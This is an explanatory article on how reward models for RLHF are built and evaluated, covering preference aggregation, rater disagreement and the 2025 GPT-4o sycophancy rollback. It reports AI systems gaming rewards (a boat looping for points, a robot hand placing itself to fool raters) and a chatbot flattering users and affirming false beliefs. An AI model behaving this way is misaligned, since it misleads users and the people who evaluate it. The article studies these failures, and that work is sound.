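# Why reward models are hard to specify and evaluate

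## What a reward model is and where it can go wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would rate that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. A language model in training writes far more text than people could grade, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

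*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three kinds of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In the first kind, developers train the model to imitate example answers. In the second, they use RLHF to adjust style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In the third, they use reinforcement learning in areas like mathematics or coding, where a program can check the result and provide the reward without a reward model, so reward models matter most for tasks that a program can't check.

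### Why developers learn a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so someone has to decide what earns reward. Writing the rule by hand is the obvious approach, but the rule can easily reward the wrong behavior. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that awarding points for intermediate steps can change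 which strategy is best, unless the designer gives those points a special form (roughly, one in which a trip that ends where it began earns nothing).

A more careful designer could have rewarded finishing the boat race, but nobody has a formula for a good summary, let alone a kind tone. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, although critics found that it tracks human judgement poorly. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but most readers will still have a view, and reaching it will take far less effort than writing a third poem. Reward learning relies on people being able to choose the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it themselves.

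### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. They started with a language model they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current model and the original poster, and paid raters to pick the better of two. These choices, about 65,000 in total, are the preference data. They then copied the language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and fitted the copy to the choices.

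The last stage was reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that this stage used a million summaries, or about fifteen machine scores for every human choice. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

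The fitting step needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, given the prompt. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the preference data:

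loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that 73% of raters choose A over B. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.73, so the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A model that scores the answers equally has a loss of 0.69, and because the raters disagree, training cannot reduce the average loss below 0.58.

They also limit how well a reward model can do on its most common test, ranking accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. On single votes about this pair, even a reward model with exactly the right gap would reach only 73%. Real votes are similarly divided. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

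The formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers to one prompt at a time. Stiennon and colleagues picked a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores higher than another may still be bad.

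The gap measures how reliably raters pick A, not how much better A is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two differ. An evaluator always values answers of type A at 1. The same evaluator values answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Comparisons will favour A by 60 to 40, which gives a fitted gap of about 0.4, even though the evaluator's valuations of B average 4.

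### From scores to a trained policy

If the highest score were the only aim, training would push the policy towards whichever answer the reward model happened to rate top. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the answers and to keep them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

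This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. After some rearranging, the objective turns out to equal a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and one particular distribution. A KL divergence never falls below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

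Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) and any constant added to the scores cancel, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). With the gap of 1 from the 73% vote and a β of 0.5, the factor is e squared, about 7.4. If the old policy gave A and B equally often, the new one gives A in 88% of the cases where it gives either, a larger majority than the 73% among the raters. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the new policy almost never gives B.

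Mistakes grow at the same rate. If the old policy almost never gives an answer but the reward model overrates it by 7 points, then with β at 0.5 the error alone multiplies that answer's odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million.

Real training only approximates this solution. Most developers use a policy gradient method such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO. These methods sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust its parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the parameters. It typically departs much less from the original policy, as measured by KL divergence, than reinforcement learning does.

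Either method raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people care about. To study the difference between the two, researchers sometimes treat a second scorer as the truth and call its output the gold reward. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. In RLHF the result is overoptimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. In an example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man wondered in a post whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the overoptimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

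### Four places where errors enter

A reward model can be wrong because what people want does not fit into one score, because raters prefer the wrong answer, or because the model generalises badly from rated answers to new ones. Tests can also pass a bad reward model.

Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems of RLHF in 2023 and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. By fundamental they mean that a full solution would require a method that is no longer RLHF, though better practice may still ease the problem. They call the distinction soft. Their survey also covers failures of the policy that can occur even when the rewards are right, such as a loss of variety in its answers. The problems that bear on the reward model sort into the four places like this:

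| Where the error enters | Tractable, as of 2023 | Fundamental, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | None | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function; one function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Ratings | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; skewed choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; raters open to deception; good data costs more; richer feedback takes more effort |
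| Generalisation | Shifts in the data as policy and reward model train together; timing of fresh ratings | Poor scores on new answers despite correct ratings; exploitation of an imperfect reward |
| Checking | Evaluation is difficult and expensive | None |

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of weighing all wants on one scale back through Bentham to the seventeenth century, and lists the assumptions behind it, including that every preference can be quantified. The usual justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF,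 since preferences drift while people are labelling and change with the framing of the question. Disagreement between people is a further difficulty. Casper and colleagues (2023) concede that this problem belongs to AI alignment in general, in which case giving up RLHF would not remove it.

Their labels for problems with the ratings depend largely on whether money and care could help. To reduce careless rating, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and gave them regular feedback. Missing information can also have a practical remedy. In one robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, raters judged a simulated hand from flat images, and training produced a hand that moved into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. Better views would have shown raters that the hand was in the wrong place. There is no such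 fix for work that raters could not judge even with all the relevant information.

A reward model can generalise badly even if the target is sound and every rating is correct. The ratings cover a finite set of answers, and many different reward models can fit them yet score other answers differently. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy towards answers unlike the rated ones, where the scores are least reliable. OpenAI had warned of a similar problem in its boat-race post, saying that a reward extrapolated by a neural network might contain "unnatural" regions of high reward. Casper and colleagues call the problem fundamental because no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of answers, but they count it as a marginal case that better sampling should reduce. Developers commonly respond by periodically collecting new ratings of the current policy's answers. Doing this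 too often wastes ratings, but waiting too long lets the policy reach answers for which the scores are worthless.

Evaluation is the only area where the survey describes the problem as purely tractable, on the grounds that developers can pay for thorough evaluations. This seems too optimistic because, as the survey itself notes, developers use a reward model when they do not know the true reward, so they have nothing to compare its scores with. They usually test it indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. The outcome depends on many incidental training choices and on human approval, the same signal that produced the reward model, so a bias that misled the first raters is likely to mislead the judges too. Spending more only adds judgements of the same kind. Public benchmarks, which began to appear in 2024, are much cheaper because they need no policy training,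 and many of them report ranking accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Lambert calls that figure "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model is a proxy for what people want and its accuracy is a proxy for how good a policy it would train.

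## Giving one score to people who disagree

Ranking accuracy treats a rater's choice as the right answer, but a second rater would often have chosen differently. Casper and colleagues found agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early RLHF papers, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had the lowest rate, which measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers they had selected mainly for writing sophisticated and varied dialogues. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

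### How much of the disagreement is error

An agreement rate cannot show whether raters made mistakes or wanted different things. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two summaries 83% of the time. Two raters then agree 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters matches a fourth rater's choice 78% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 17% of people sincerely prefer the other summary. The figures are the same. Stiennon and colleagues observed similar rates. Their raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

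Asking the same person twice gives a better idea of how unsteady the ratings are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had people repeat 75 comparisons, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better. So people can disagree with themselves about as often as with one another. Some of this may be carelessness, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that some raters may also have no preference about the pair and state one only because the task requires it.

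In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind the disagreements. They took two data sets of 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons, each judged by at least three people, and found that raters favoured different answers in 39% and 24% of cases, leaving out those where nobody felt strongly. They then read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers had to infer the causes from the text, and they agreed only moderately well when they labelled the same cases separately. Even so, errors are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in these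 two data sets.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged each separately. Some raters who disagreed overall probably saw the same merits and faults but weighed them differently.

### What one score does with a split vote

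Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the gap would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority hardly cared. If getting the answer they prefer is worth 1 point to each person in the majority and 10 to each in the minority, B is better by an average of 3.4 points per person. But with β at 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would give A 98% of the time after training.

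A single inattentive rater can produce the same data as a divided population. Casper and colleagues imagine one who often overlooks B's merit and so chooses A in 60% of comparisons. That rater needs better information, but the divided population already has all the information it needs, so someone has to decide whose preference should prevail.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model does not receive as input. It includes who the rater was, which instructions they followed and random lapses of judgement. They proved that standard preference learning combines ratings across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

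Borda(A) = average of P(A over B) across the other answers B

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the one in the data, since otherwise changing that answer's score would reduce the loss. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

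Random error does little harm under this rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to people. When people want different things, the scores can produce a different ranking, and no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

Other voting rules can pick a different winner from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three answers, A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

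| Rule | Method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the answer with the fewest first places, then recount | A, by 12 to 11 over B once C has gone |
| Ranked pairs | Follow the majority on each pair; if the results form a circle, ignore the narrowest | B, after ignoring A's 12–11 win over B |

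A standard reward model would rank C highest, although only six voters make it their first choice and 13 prefer B. Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the pool gains a copy of A with a typo, which every voter ranks directly below A, the Borda totals become 43 for A, 40 for C and 35 for B. A moves from last place to first, although no voter has changed their mind about the original three. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard reward learning is vulnerable to them. Giving less weight to answers with many others close to them fixes the problem, provided the developer can say which answers count as close.

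Borda count in effect replaces each person's valuation of an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles. This discards how strongly people feel, which matters most for a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students never find out how they could afford college. The researchers concede that counting intensity in full would instead favour whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

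Developers often discard still more information by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, so a 51–49 split looks the same as a unanimous choice. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even reward models trained on every vote favoured one answer about as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring A becomes

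P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A large σ marks an answer whose value varies with the hidden context, and collecting more data will not make it shrink.

They tested the idea on comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model was not given the criterion used for each comparison. For the mean-and-spread model, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

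The spread can also help guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The two new versions initially did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range lowered those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons about two points below the standard model's. The benefit therefore came from the decision to give the worst case more weight, which is a value judgement that the data did not supply.

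Disagreement between individual people has proved harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a reward model could tell a pair of responses that strongly divided raters from a pair they agreed on. Guessing would succeed half the time. Ordinary reward models, with a small gap in scores taken as the sign of disagreement, succeeded 40% to 49% of the time, while the researchers' own distributional models succeeded 58% to 65% of the time. On one data set, their mean-and-spread model and an ordinary one had almost the same ranking accuracy, 66.4% and 66.3%, so this usual test would not have shown the difference between them.

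### Whose preferences should count

When a question divides people, the developer still has to decide how a chatbot should answer it. One option is to set a single standard and train raters to apply it. Lambert and colleagues argue that the organisation building an application has to be accountable for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. An explicit standard gives outsiders something definite to criticise, and it can also make ratings more consistent. On the summarisation project, agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on cases they had discussed with one another.

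A written standard overrules people who disagree with it before any rating begins, and a developer can hire raters who share its views. Casper and colleagues raise this concern about OpenAI, which selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. Raters in OpenAI's unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which suggests that screening did not create the consensus, although both groups came from the same vendors. A written standard can also fail once a policy is trained against it.

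Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule openly, since any method that turns many people's ratings into one score already uses one. They do not claim that a perfect rule exists, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule meeting a short list of reasonable conditions lets a single voter always decide. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and developers use the chosen rule to combine the rankings before fitting a reward model. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, and the rule combines the predictions.

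An explicit rule for combining ratings lets developers check, for example, whether raters can gain by lying. They sometimes can under Borda count, and also when a developer averages ratings. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can report 0 to lower the average from 5 to 4, though the median would stay at 6.

Juries are expensive, however. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one rating per comparison to cover more comparisons. With only one comparison per rater, a developer cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a cheaper improvement than a jury, which is to collect two comparisons from each rater. Under certain assumptions, this can reveal the mix of preferences. The developer must still decide who gets a vote and which rule to use.

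A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each answer a single score. It trains a policy to do as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival policy. For the 23 voters, the ideal policy would give B seven times in eleven, A three times, and C, the Borda winner, once. Every voter's favourite still appears some of the time, but two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers by chance.

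Personalised reward models score answers differently for each user instead of settling disagreements by vote. This suits disagreements over length, format or technical detail, where one user's preference doesn't affect the others. It works less well when the answer could affect third parties. Raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues also disagreed about whether a chatbot should suggest acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, which affects the pet as well as the user. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also requires predicting each user's preferences from very little data.

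*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with criteria for what that user wanted. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to each question that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human checkers scored the preferred answers at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the rejected ones at about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored slightly lower on general quality, at 4.3 to 4.7 against 4.9 to 5.0, so the paired answers differ in more than personal fit.

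The best reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The models had no information about the user in this main test, so their success came from the overlap between personal and general preferences, and perhaps partly from style. Simple classifiers that used only features such as word frequencies and sentence length reached 61% to 65%. With the user's actual criteria, Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99%, which suggests that the hard part is working out what the user wants. Pasting the user's past questions into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate model first used that history to predict the user's criteria.

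Ma and colleagues also checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy. They used six reward models to guide a small language model, first by best-of-16 sampling and then by PPO without a KL penalty. A larger model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although the paper calls the benchmark "a faithful predictor". Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below, but with six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The most accurate reward model produced the best policy under both methods, but the least accurate, which chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time, produced the second best.

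## The GPT-4o update that learned to please its users

Choosing whose ratings to count does not help much if those people share a bias. A common bias is to prefer answers that agree with the person asking. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, where the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or usefulness. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout.

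### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, several times after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made these updates. Staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. That model first learned to imitate good answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rated each answer on whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

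The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

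OpenAI states all of this as fact but is less certain about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the signals' weights or the result of removing only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

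Reducing the primary signal's weight could change which answer gets the higher reward, even if neither signal's scores change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the candid answer's reward is 0.4 points higher. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer's reward is 0.5 points higher.

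### Why the tests passed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The update's results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

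OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings were weak evidence that it gave better advice.

The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no tester explicitly raised it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because of a few subjective complaints. It launched the update, citing positive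 signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data in this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. The testers had the only evidence relevant to the problem, because every favourable metric either did not measure sycophancy or could have risen because of it. Still, the decision to launch is easier to criticise in hindsight, since vague unease about tone must be common before a launch. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good.

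### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers had reason to expect this kind of failure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and the researchers used these labels to predict which answer raters preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but the effect was modest, as no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

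A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest, so the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive. The reward model Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 preferred them to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's question, so at least some of their errors probably came from persuasion rather than flattery.

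Agreeing with the user is often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons: the Anthropic data; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which had raters in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

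| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

So part of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data may be a preference for confirming true claims. The data is still risky, because a reward model can learn from valid claims to score agreement highly and then do the same when the claims are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models to test it.

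The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying for anyone who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because both kinds of data come from people judging replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest here, because raters who hold a false belief tend to reward answers that share it. The three data sets differ in too many other ways to show whether this is correct.

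### How training amplifies a small bias

The main contribution of Shapira and colleagues is to work out when a bias among raters makes the trained policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their measure of rater bias is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one. The average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting policy gives each answer.

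If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, ln(P / (1 − P)) equals the difference between the two answers' scores. B is then the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, so whenever B is above zero, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, B is about 0.5.

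B can be negative even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, yet B is about −0.09, because the log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. When the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, even a positive B may not mean that the reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They prove that the fitted reward still favours agreement if B is positive and large enough compared with the error in the fit.

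Next comes the effect of training, which multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β), with β as the weight of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.) For the two groups of answers, this gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(score/β) over the answers in a group, weighted by the old policy. Sycophancy therefore rises when M(agree) is larger than M(correct).

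Suppose the old policy agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the raters' 62–38 preference for agreement leads the reward model to score every agreeing answer 0.5 above every correcting one. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^5, or about 148. The new odds are 148 to 9, so the policy now agrees about 94% of the time.

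| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

If the raters instead favoured correction 62–38, the same arithmetic with a β of 0.1 would cut the share of agreeing answers from 10% to less than 0.1%. The result also depends on the starting share. With raters favouring agreement again, a policy that initially agreed in only one of a thousand answers would rise to 13%, far below 94% but still a large increase.

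When optimisation is weak, the two groups' average scores are enough to predict the direction of change, but when it is strong, a few extreme scores can decide it. For example, if every correction scores 1, while 5% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0, corrections have a much higher average. With β at 1, the policy becomes less sycophantic, as a developer who checked only the averages would expect. With β at 0.1, the few overrated answers dominate M(agree), and the policy ends up agreeing almost all the time despite the lower average score for agreement.

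Best-of-n sampling can have a similar effect, although it depends on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gap between their scores. If one answer in ten agrees with the user and the reward model always ranks those answers first, the top-ranked of 16 answers will agree with the user 81% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took prompts written by Sharma's team, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. They then scored the answers with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic as n grew, while on the others it made them less sycophantic. The researchers used different instructions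 to produce the two kinds of answer and did not control for length or tone, so style may partly explain the scores.

This dependence on the prompt may explain why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. When they used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n sampling, the chosen answers deferred less to users' stated beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work became more biased towards what they wanted to hear.

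The derivation assumes unlimited ratings, a single reward and exact optimisation. But OpenAI had several signals, and a thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two. It still shows why weakening the primary signal could have had such a visible effect. Once the combined reward favours the flattering answer even slightly, training can make that answer the usual one.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

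Shapira and colleagues propose to leave the raters alone and correct the reward. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that agrees:

λ = β × ln(M(agree) / M(correct)), or zero if this is negative

In the worked example λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 10%. The paper proves that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so it should preserve as much as possible of whatever else the reward teaches. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds sycophancy steady on average, though it may still rise on some prompts.

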